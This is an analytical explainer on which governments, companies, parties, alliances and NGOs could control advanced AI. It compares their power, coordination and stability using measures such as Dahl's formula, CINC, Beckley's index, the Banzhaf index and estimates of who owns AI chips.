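# Comparing the power, coordination and stability of the actors who could control advanced AI

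## What it means to control advanced AI, and which properties of an actor matter

Control of advanced AI is the ability to decide what the most capable AI systems are built to do, who may use them, and whether they run at all. In late 2026 no single organisation has all of this control. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the leading models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Other companies make the chips and run the data centres. Governments buy models, restrict them and occasionally forbid them, while political parties, alliances, standard-setting bodies and campaigning organisations put pressure on those governments and companies. All of these are actors, meaning people, organisations or groups of organisations that can make a decision and carry it out. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists these actors separately from the tools each can use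 and the ways outsiders influence them.

*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), from the American research institute RAND, describes four scenarios for who might control advanced AI: American companies develop it with little interference, the US government seizes development, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, or governments, firms and universities form an international consortium. The situation in 2026 fits none of them well. American companies still build leading models, but in June the US government forced one developer to withdraw its best models and asked another to restrict its customers. Whether those companies were in control that month depends on how control is defined.

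### Four kinds of control

Building a system is the most familiar kind of control. Anthropic built Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). As the builder, Anthropic chose to add those guardrails.

An actor can direct how an AI system is used without having built it. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

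A third actor may be able to deny the system to others. On 12 June 2026 an export-control order required Anthropic to suspend all use of Mythos and Fable by foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for its customers. The US Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Denying others a system usually takes far less than building one, and it doesn't always take legal authority. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which models how nations compete for independent control of their AI, cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as one direct way to exploit a rival's weak points.

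Finally, an actor can take a system, or the company behind it, away from its builder. The closest recent example is Nexperia, which makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. In autumn 2025 the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs invoked an emergency law over the company and gained the right to block or reverse its decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). A frontier AI developer would be harder to take over in any useful sense, because a minister who can overrule the board still needs the engineers to keep working.

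An actor can have one of these abilities without the others. The Commerce Department could switch off Mythos for two weeks, but it could not have trained Mythos. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a general definition that helps distinguish real control from apparent control. An actor is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. The paper adds that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it, since disruption alone can leave everyone unable to achieve their goals. Control of AI is therefore not a fixed quantity that actors divide among themselves.

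### Power as resources and power as outcomes

Analysts who compare actors usually start with power, and they often fail to distinguish what an actor has from what it can get done. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts cars down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

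Dahl put this into a formula. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that one response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it, the professor's power over his holiday reading, M, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If the probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power relation. M is negative if a request makes the requested action less likely, for example if a son reliably goes swimming because his father asked him to stay home and mow the lawn.

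The subtraction matters because compliance alone is weak evidence of power. Anthropic was selling access to Fable until the order came and restored access once the order ended, so p₂ was presumably close to zero and the government's power over that decision close to one. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear, because developers sometimes stage releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it first limited Mythos to a group of key partners. OpenAI might have done something similar unasked, but it complained that such a process should not become "the long-term default", which suggests that it would not have gone so far. Revealed power is power inferred from who got their way in a dispute. Because p₂ can't be observed directly, anyone making that inference has to estimate what would have happened without the dispute.

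The alternative is to count power resources, which include money, force, legal authority, chips, votes and anything else an actor could use to get its way. Dahl called these the base of power and described the base as inert, because an actor has to exploit it by some means, often a promise or a threat. The resulting power has a limited scope, which is the range of things the actor can get B to do. Export-control law is one such base. The order of 12 June was one means of using it, and a warning is another. A senior White House official has said that the administration would probably use the controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a critical commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If companies now give way in advance, the government's power has grown, but a list of its formal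 orders would not show the increase.

Dahl thought that comparing actors' resources tells us about their power only to the extent that it lets us infer how others will respond to them. That seems right, and it limits what any ranking by money or chips can show. But outcomes are also hard to rank, because different kinds can't be added together. Dahl could almost always get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to say who had more power, because no single scale combines the kind of response, the number of people who respond and the change in probability. Asking whether the US government is more powerful than OpenAI raises the same problem until someone specifies the decision at stake.

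### Why power is not enough

Two further properties affect whether an actor can turn power into lasting control. Coordination ability is how well an actor's members, or several actors together, can agree on an aim and carry it out, whether they decide by vote, command or consensus. Stability is the chance that an actor, its leadership or its commitments will last for a given period. Any claim about stability has to state the period, because a government can be very likely to last until the next election but much less likely to last beyond it.

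The European Union under Viktor Orbán's veto is a fair example of a rich group of countries that struggles to act together. Most important foreign policy decisions need every member government's consent, so one refusal is enough to stop them. Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the matter, called Orbán's Hungary the Kremlin's most effective single point of obstruction inside the bloc. Even readers who discount that wording can accept that one member's veto can obstruct the rest. The members' combined economic size therefore predicts little about what they will do together when one of them objects.

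Orbán's own government had the opposite problem. His party, Fidesz, won its fourth consecutive supermajority in 2022, when the party that would beat it barely existed, according to Central European Times' *Hungary's political earthquake* (2026). Fidesz would have ranked very high on power and discipline alone, but on 12 April 2026 it fell to 55 of 199 seats, while Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138, according to the near-final count in Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). Parliament kept its power to amend the constitution, but control of that power passed from Fidesz to Tisza.

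A court can take control of a company away from its owner, even when the company is rich and tightly run. Wingtech Technology indirectly held the shares in Nexperia and had no rival shareholders to persuade. In 2025, a chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Nexperia's chief executive, appointed a temporary director with decisive voting rights, and moved all but one of the shares to an administrator, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. A decade earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made the general point in a comment on Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He argued that an economically dominant AI firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made a large exception for very fast and unexpected jumps in capability.

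Commitments can fail even when the actor survives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. A state's intentions change when its officials change, and officials may change their minds once they have far more power. A rival might therefore not rely on such a promise even if it fully believes the promise today. Standard models of these promises don't account for this because they treat a state's underlying intentions as fixed.

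### Whose decision?

Nexperia was vulnerable because it was a nested actor, meaning one that is part of another actor or under its legal authority. Most of the actors that matter for AI are nested. A state contains parties, agencies, courts and leaders, and a company contains a board, investors and staff. Chin and colleagues observe that organisations, departments, teams and individuals are nested in the same way, and that each can set its own goals. They conclude that any claim about control has to specify who is in control and at what level.

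According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister's order in the Nexperia affair was separate from the court proceedings, and the Netherlands did not take over the chipmaker. Individual board members started the proceedings, and the court suspended the chief executive on its own assessment. The separation mattered in practice, because the minister's order was later suspended while the court's measures stayed in force. An assessor who had treated the Dutch state as one actor would have expected the two to end together.

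Any claim about what "the United States wants" has the same problem. Rob Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, while the president opposes binding regulation. A bill on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override a presidential veto. The public, the two chambers and the president are therefore separate actors when predicting whether a law will pass.

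The same analysis applies to companies. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces policies that his senior staff instantly obey, until an investigator discovers that the head of sales suggested every one of them beforehand. Anyone judging from the organisation chart would wrongly conclude that the president was in control, and only the order of events reveals the head of sales's influence. The June export order even divided Anthropic's workforce, since its ban on foreign nationals covered the company's own employees.

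Sometimes, though, it makes sense to treat several actors as one. Patell and Guest treat the US government as the main actor, although private companies seem to be the most motivated and able to build powerful AI. They give three reasons: the government can buy strategic capabilities from those companies, the two may become more closely linked, and foreign governments may believe in close links that don't exist. Chinese military researchers, for instance, saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. A general in Beijing might therefore reasonably treat the US government and its AI companies as one unit, though a judge hearing a dispute between them could not.

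An assessor must not count the same compute (computing capacity for AI) under both a state and a company. Suppose that a state has 100 units of compute within its borders, that one company owns 60 of them, and that a rival state has 50. A table that credits the state with 100, the company with 60 and the rival with 50 contains 210 units, though only 150 exist. The simplest fix is to assign the 60 units to whoever actually decides their use on the question at hand. If that is the company, the assessor should list the state's legal authority over it as a separate resource, which matters only if officials are willing to use it and the company would comply.

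### Decisive strategic advantage

How much the comparison matters depends on how far ahead one actor could get. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all other actors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Patell and Guest's version, the holder secures its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an actor has such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from attack itself.

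Whether AI could confer such a lead is unsettled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent proponent, who thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest are doubtful, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a point that seems more important, that a very advanced system might overwhelm opponents who have today's AI but give no decisive edge over opponents who are one step behind. The answer depends mainly on whether a lead compounds. If each system helps to design a better one quickly enough, a gap of months could grow much larger, unless the returns to each step diminish.

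So far the gaps between the leading AI companies look small. In June 2026, Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. A company can also lose its lead if its model is stolen, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that with current security nobody can prevent a determined state from stealing one.

If capability stays this widely spread, it matters much less who controls which system. A developer that withholds its model, or a government that bans it, changes very little when users can switch to one nearly as good. Users would do much the same either way, so in Dahl's formula p₁ and p₂ move closer together and M shrinks towards zero. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said that other publicly available models had workarounds similar to those that had alarmed the government. Actors would still differ in wealth,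 armies and legal authority, but controlling a particular AI system would add little to those differences.

If one project did pull ahead of the others, it would matter a great deal who directed it, who could shut it down and who would inherit it after an election or a court order. People also disagree about whether a company, a state or a faction inside one could reach that position, and the answer depends on which kind of actor is considered. In the 2014 discussion, a commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Katja Grace found that plausible for the country as a whole, but thought it would have been hard for any small group within it to do the same.

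## Measuring power across states, companies, parties and NGOs

Political scientists have spent about sixty years measuring the power of states, and have put far less effort into measuring the power of other actors. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that Dahl's test is almost impossible to apply between countries. Most measures therefore count resources such as soldiers, steel production and GDP, which researchers hope rise and fall with power.

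### Two ways to count a state's resources

The most widely used proxy is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current release of a dataset that scholars began in the 1960s, gives scores for 1816 to 2022. A state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) writes the formula as

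CINC = (TPR + UPR + ISPR + ECR + MER + MPR) / 6

where the terms are the state's shares of total population, urban population, iron and steel production, primary energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. A state with a score of 1 would have all the world's people, soldiers and steelworks. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation of a software package for conflict research.

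The table below estimates the index for about 2024. The shares are rounded from the kind of figures that the United Nations, the World Steel Association, the Energy Institute and two defence institutes, SIPRI and IISS, publish, so they only approximate the official method.

| Share of world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
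| Iron and steel production | 53% | 4% |
| Primary energy consumption | 27% | 15% |
| Military expenditure | 12% | 37% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| **Average (CINC)** | **0.23** | **0.12** |

By this measure China has almost twice the power of the United States. Nearly three-quarters of the gap comes from steel. The other five shares average 0.17 for China and 0.14 for the United States. Steel output is a poor guide to who can train an AI model, though it was a sensible guide to who could build battleships in 1914. Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability* lists second-hand scores for 2007 that already put China ahead by 0.199 to 0.142, although few strategists would have called it the stronger of the two at the time.

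The equal weights are also hard to defend. Having 12% of the world's people adds as much to a state's score as accounting for 12% of the world's military spending, although a large population can be a burden in war as well as an asset.

That burden is the starting point for the political scientist Michael Beckley. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading, because a country has liabilities as well as assets. It has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on rivalry with other states. Qing China's economy was several times the size of Britain's in 1839, by most estimates, and Britain still won the First Opium War. Beckley's proxy for net resources multiplies GDP by GDP per person:

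Power = GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

The formula uses GDP per person as a proxy for how much output is left once people have met their needs, rather than subtracting the cost of those needs directly. The second form of the equation shows how heavily this penalizes population. An additional person raises a country's score only if they add more than half of the existing GDP per person, whereas under plain GDP anyone who produces anything raises the score.

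World Bank figures for 2024 put US GDP at about $29.2 trillion, or $86,000 per person, and China's at about $18.7 trillion, or $13,300 per person. Multiplying GDP by GDP per person gives the United States a score about ten times China's. These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for China's lower prices, using purchasing power parity, raises its GDP to about $38.2 trillion and reduces the ratio to 2.4.

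Surplus domestic product, a measure Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, makes the subtraction explicit by deducting from GDP the cost of keeping the population alive at bare subsistence. If subsistence costs $3 per person per day (an illustrative figure), the deduction for China is about $1.5 trillion a year, or only 4% of its GDP at purchasing power parity. The deduction would have taken up much of a poor agrarian economy's GDP in 1839, but it barely affects the comparison today.

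| Measure, about 2024 | US score divided by China's |
|---|---|
| CINC | 0.5 |
| GDP, purchasing power parity | 0.8 |
| Surplus domestic product, purchasing power parity | 0.8 |
| GDP, market exchange rates | 1.6 |
| Beckley, purchasing power parity | 2.4 |
| Beckley, market exchange rates | 10 |

The highest ratio is about twenty times the lowest. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that measures of power correlate strongly with one another, and that the choice between them is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study. That can be true across nearly two hundred countries, since any sensible measure puts Germany above Malta, but it is little help in comparing the two countries at the top. Forecasts differ as well. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) finds that Chinese capabilities overtake American ones before 2060 in 26 scenarios, most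 often in the early 2040s, whereas by CINC they did so at least nineteen years ago.

Beckley tested his approach on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two centuries, and found that net measures identified the winners more accurately than gross ones such as GDP and CINC. But the formula gives some strange results outside the great powers. At market exchange rates, Switzerland's score is about nine times India's, although India has nuclear weapons and roughly 160 times as many people. At purchasing power parity, India's score is about twice Switzerland's. Because the choice of price adjustment can reverse a ranking like this, the measure is safest for comparing countries that are far apart in power.

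Another objection to using GDP per person, which matters more for AI than for conventional war, is that it is an average, and a government can concentrate its resources. The Soviet Union was much poorer per person than the United States when it built its first atomic bomb. To build a leading AI model, a country needs perhaps a few thousand very good engineers and a great deal of computing capacity, and average income is a poor indicator of whether it has them.

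### Learning the measure from past disputes

Beckley and the designers of CINC both chose a formula first and tested it afterwards. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, instead derived their formula from past disputes. Their machine-learning system combines several prediction methods to estimate how a militarised dispute between two states would end. It uses the same raw data as CINC but keeps the components separate for each state. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score is relational in Dahl's sense, since a state has a separate score against each opponent and no overall rank.

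Researchers usually turn CINC, the older index, into a capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both states' scores. On the estimates above, China's ratio against the United States is 0.66. Carroll and Kenkel found that the ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes ended, while DOE did better by an order of magnitude. Since both use the same underlying data, CINC's weakness must lie largely in how it combines them. Averaging six shares throws away information that helps to predict who wins, such as whether a state's strength lies in its soldiers or its factories.

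Changing the measure also changed a substantive finding. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues with DOE, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing order has a preponderance of power, contrary to the original result. Replacing the standard measure with DOE in 18 other analyses of pairs of states usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

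DOE may still predict outcomes only modestly well, because its order-of-magnitude improvement is over a measure that predicted almost nothing. The score is also hard to explain to a minister, because no short formula connects a country's steel output to its chance of winning. It is trained only on disputes that happened, and governments tend to avoid fights they expect to lose badly, so the data include too few of the most lopsided contests. A score based on two centuries of armed disputes might also transfer poorly to nonviolent contests over export licences or model weights.

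Even a good measure of who would win a war doesn't show who will fight one. *The Balance of Power and War* compares pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 using CINC. When the analysis accounts for who started each confrontation, the stronger country is more likely to be the aggressor, but when it doesn't, pairs with unequal power are less likely to fight. These results support opposing theories of war, and both effects on the chance of conflict are negligible. CINC may be a bad proxy here too, but the results are a reason not to infer an actor's intentions from its resources.

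### Companies and the revenue error

None of these indices works for companies, because they rely on measures such as population and steel production, which don't apply to OpenAI or Nvidia. The usual shortcut is to rank company revenue alongside national GDP, which leads to claims that a retailer is bigger than Belgium.

A company's revenue and a country's GDP measure different things. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $3. Their revenues add up to $6, but GDP rises by only $3, because GDP counts only the value each producer adds. The company figure that corresponds to GDP is value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other firms. This roughly equals profit plus pay plus depreciation.

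Market valuations are even less comparable to GDP. Singh and Reuel (2025) write in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that firms such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries, and that this helps them negotiate global partnerships. But a valuation is what investors would pay today for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is a country's output in one year. A high valuation does add to a company's power in one way, because the company can use its shares to buy others.

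Singapore is a useful test because Singh and Reuel cite it as a country whose economy depends on technology companies. They put the technology industry's contribution to its GDP at 17.7% in 2024. The table compares Singapore with Alphabet, Google's parent company, using Alphabet's accounts and Singapore's budget for 2024, both in rounded US dollars.

| What is compared | Alphabet | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
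| Market valuation with GDP | $2,300 billion | $547 billion |
| Revenue with GDP | $350 billion | $547 billion |
| Value added with GDP | about $180 billion | $547 billion |
| Money that could be redirected, at most | $125 billion | $84 billion |

Alphabet doesn't publish its value added, so the third row is an estimate. It adds operating profit of $112 billion, depreciation of $15 billion and about $55 billion in pay, which assumes that 183,000 employees earn an average of $300,000 each, including shares. Other plausible pay figures would change the total by perhaps $20 billion either way. The gap between revenue and value added would be much larger for a supermarket chain, which passes most of its revenue on to suppliers. An AI developer that spends more on rented computing than it earns in revenue could have negative value added and still be powerful, so value added is an imperfect measure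 of power.

The last row is the most relevant to power. Alphabet's operations brought in $125 billion in cash, before investment. It spent about $52 billion of that on equipment and buildings and about $70 billion on dividends and share buybacks, but its management could have spent the money differently. Singapore's entire annual budget was about $84 billion, much of which had to go to schools, hospitals and the armed forces. Alphabet therefore has more money to redirect in a year, even though Singapore is three times its size by value added.

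Comparing reserves would change the answer again. Singapore's official foreign reserves exceed $350 billion, while Alphabet holds about $96 billion in cash and securities. However, Singapore's government needs the elected president's consent to spend reserves that earlier governments built up.

The same correction narrows the gap between Alphabet and the United States. American GDP is about 160 times Alphabet's value added, but most of it belongs to households and firms. Most federal spending goes to pensions, health care and interest that existing law requires. Congress approved about $1.8 trillion of discretionary spending in 2024, or 14 times Alphabet's operating cash flow, and the president can redirect much less without a new vote.

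In *States versus Corporations* (2017), Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk compare company revenue with government revenue and find that most of the hundred largest earners are companies. This is a better measure than the popular rankings, which credit a government with its citizens' whole income. But it still overstates companies' resources relative to governments', because a company owes most of its revenue to suppliers and a tax office doesn't. They also point out that some of the largest companies belong to states, so a ranking that lists the Chinese government and its oil companies separately shows one owner as several competitors.

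### Force and the authority to make law

Alphabet's extra $41 billion wouldn't help it much if Singapore's police came to its offices. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Money is a poor measure of force because the most important part of a threat costs nothing until someone carries it out.

States have not always had a monopoly on force. Singh and Reuel note that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes by the 19th century. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) lists current exceptions, including military contractors that could deploy autonomous weapons with less accountability than a government, and Mexican drug cartels that have used malware against journalists. Still, no AI company could defend a data centre against the host country's army. For most comparisons,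 it is reasonable to treat a company's own force as close to zero and to measure a state's by its soldiers and military spending.

Legal authority is harder to measure. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, which for Alphabet would have meant about $25 billion on its 2024 revenue, though regulators rarely fine anyone the maximum. No such cap limits what a company could lose from an order to stop serving a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. An assessor can list which orders an official may lawfully give, how quickly a court could suspend them and what the penalty for disobedience is. Turning that list into a number would mean guessing how often companies comply, because companies that comply quietly leave few records.

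### Structural power

An actor can also have structural power, which means it sets the terms on which others act without having to issue orders. The political economist Susan Strange did much to establish the term. Following the philosopher Steven Lukes, Srivastava and Bullock place structural power between instrumental and discursive power. Instrumental power is direct influence over a decision, for example through lobbying or campaign donations. Structural power comes from an advantageous position, such as a market share so dominant that the company sets the agenda, or a bank's status as too big to fail. Discursive power shapes what people want and how they see themselves.

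In many countries, a company that lobbies against a tax has to report its spending. But if the finance ministry never proposes the tax because officials expect the company to move abroad, there is no lobbying to report and no dispute whose outcome an assessor could examine. Dahl's formula doesn't fit this case, because the company has done nothing. An assessor could extend it by comparing how the ministry behaves with the company present and with it absent, but that comparison is far more speculative.

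Governments hold structural power too. Srivastava and Bullock give the example of American export controls on semiconductors, which exploit other countries' dependence on a supply chain. Governments can also depend on companies. India's government has said that it must have its own "sovereign AI", and France's AI commission has warned that falling behind in AI undermines French sovereignty. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, and it regards its own chips as integral to that. A government could meet this definition and still depend on an American company for every chip.

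The most workable proxy is probably what others would lose without the actor. Suppose one supplier sells $10 billion of cloud services, and its customers would lose $1 billion by switching to a competitor. Another sells $1 billion of a specialised part, and its customers would lose $50 billion in output without it. The first supplier has ten times the revenue, but losing the second would cost customers fifty times as much. The estimate needs a time limit, because a part that nobody can replace this year may have three suppliers in five years. It also covers only the material side of structural power, so it doesn't measure how far a dominant company has shaped the technical standards that its competitors adopt.

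### How states and AI companies change each other's power

The measures so far treat each actor's power as a quantity it holds separately. In CINC, all states' shares also add up to one, so a state can gain only if others lose. Singh and Reuel reject this zero-sum view for governments and AI companies. They sort relations between the two into four kinds, depending on which side acts and whether the other side's power grows or shrinks.

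A company can strengthen a state by supplying surveillance tools or military systems, or by raising productivity and therefore tax revenue. A state can strengthen a company with subsidies, priority access to energy and chips, or protection from antitrust cases. A company can also weaken a state by moving to a country with looser rules, or by keeping so much about its models secret that regulators can't judge them. Singh and Reuel give the example of OpenAI refusing to disclose GPT-4's architecture and training details. A state can weaken a company through fines, data rules, export restrictions or, where it controls the grid, the threat of cutting off electricity. That threat grows as companies need more electricity, and Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the current amount.

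They divide each of the four relations into political, economic and technical mechanisms, which gives twelve boxes. This is a useful checklist because it prompts an assessor to look for cooperation as well as conflict. A military contract, for instance, belongs in two boxes because it gives the government a new capability and gives the company revenue and an official who doesn't want it to fail.

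The framework is an incomplete measure of power because it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. It lists a school course on AI literacy and a ban on chip exports in the same row, as ways for a state to weaken companies. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they look only at major powers and that it's often unclear whether companies undermine a state on purpose. The second limitation is fairly minor, because a regulator that can't inspect a model faces the same obstacle whether the developer kept it closed to avoid oversight or to keep out competitors.

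Srivastava and Bullock think that governments will try to control AI infrastructure while also governing through it, and they don't expect technology companies to replace states. If they are right, a single ranking of states and companies will be wrong even with perfect data, because part of each side's power is access to the other's.

### Votes, appointments and public trust

Political parties get their power from votes, which give them the right to fill offices, so they look tiny on any measure of money. All the 2024 campaigns for federal office in the United States together spent about $16 billion, while the winners gained influence over a budget of nearly $7 trillion.

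A party's share of seats can be a misleading measure of its power. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, two parties hold 49 each, a third holds 2, and a law needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so the party with 2 seats is as useful a partner as the others. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if a given party left. Here the count is two for each party, so each has a third of the voting power.

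Hungary's 2026 election gives the opposite result. Changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the 199 seats, or 133, and Tisza had 138 on the near-final count. Tisza could reach 133 alone, and no coalition could reach it without Tisza. On constitutional questions, Tisza therefore had a Banzhaf score of 1 and Fidesz had a score of 0, even though Fidesz kept more than a quarter of the seats.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is false when two parties refuse to work together, and it assumes that all members of a party vote the same way. These assumptions make it better at identifying which parties could be decisive than at predicting which ones will be.

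Appointments are easier to observe than their effects. An assessor can count the ministers, judges and regulators a party has chosen and weight them by what each office can decide. In *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, Morelli, Ogliari and Hong take a similar approach to ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East, using the ethnicity of cabinet members as a proxy for political power. For military power, they train a machine-learning measure on the characteristics of groups and the outcomes of civil conflicts, much as Carroll and Kenkel did for states. They find that the imbalance between a group's military and political power is crucial to whether it fights. This is a good argument against adding different kinds of power together, because a combined score would hide the imbalance. A company with great technical power and few allies in government might be in a comparable position, though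 nobody has shown that the finding applies to companies.

NGOs have no legislative seats or armies, and most have little money. In *The Authority Trap* (2017), the political scientists Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong treat an NGO's authority as the deference it receives from particular audiences, including governments, companies, the public and other NGOs. A few large organisations, such as Amnesty International, have authority with several audiences, while most have it with one or none. The leading organisations have to moderate their demands to keep that authority, which is the trap in the title. They can end up winning changes that their audiences would have accepted fairly easily, which is weak evidence of power by Dahl's definition.

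This suggests measuring deference separately for each audience, for example by how often officials consult an organisation, how often journalists cite it and how often other NGOs copy its positions. Budgets and membership numbers are poor substitutes, but even these measures track attention more directly than influence. An AI safety group may publish a demand a month before a government adopts it, even though officials had already decided to do so. Surveys of public trust have a similar weakness, since people can trust an organisation but ignore its advice. Srivastava and Bullock think discursive power may be the hardest kind to measure for companies as well, because corporate spending leaves records, while a change in what people want is difficult to trace to anyone.

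### Which kinds of power can be measured

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes another set of categories: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. It applies these to people, the state and enterprises, and adds some AI systems as a fourth actor, arguing that they already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement. It says this claim is about how the systems function and doesn't require AI to be a person or conscious. A row for AI systems would be hard to fill in today without counting the same power twice, once for the system and once for the company that runs it.

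The table below therefore covers only human organisations. "Yes" means that published figures measure the resource fairly directly, and "partly" means that they measure something close to it. "No" means that the actor may have this kind of power but no good measure exists, and "none" means that the actor normally lacks it. Entries for alliances mostly repeat their members' resources, so adding the two would count most of those resources twice.

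| Actor | Money it can redirect | Force | Authority to make law | Structural power | Votes and appointments | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes: budgets, reserves | Yes: personnel, spending | Partly: legal powers, penalties | Partly: others' dependence | Partly: votes in international bodies | Partly: surveys |
| Companies | Yes, if they publish accounts | Usually none | None | Partly: cost of switching | Partly: lobbying and donations | Partly: surveys |
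| Parties | Yes, where law requires disclosure | Usually none of their own | Partly: seats, Banzhaf index | No: control of the agenda | Yes: seats, offices held | Yes: elections, polls |
| Alliances | Partly: common budgets | Partly: forces that members pledge | Partly: treaty powers | Partly: outsiders' dependence | Yes: voting rules | Partly: surveys |
| NGOs | Yes, where they publish accounts | None | None | No: influence on standards | No: effect on votes | Partly: deference by audience |

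## Who holds the chips, models and supply chains

Neither CINC nor a company's accounts show who has the compute to train and run advanced AI. Published estimates of compute measure four different things: who owns the chips, who uses them, which country they are in, and who can stop others from getting more. One chip can have a different holder in each sense. For example, a Singaporean cloud company might own a chip in a Malaysian data centre and rent it to a Chinese developer, while the US government might decide whether the company can buy another.

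### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch counts compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, Epoch divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million units. The conversion doesn't account for differences in memory and software, and Epoch considers it most accurate for training models.

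Companies rarely disclose which chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates each manufacturer's sales, mainly from revenue and average prices, and divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's in-house chips to those companies and all of Huawei's to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch checks those estimates against the customers' capital spending. For example, analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. The same share in 2025 would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

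By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Companies based in China together owned just over 5%.

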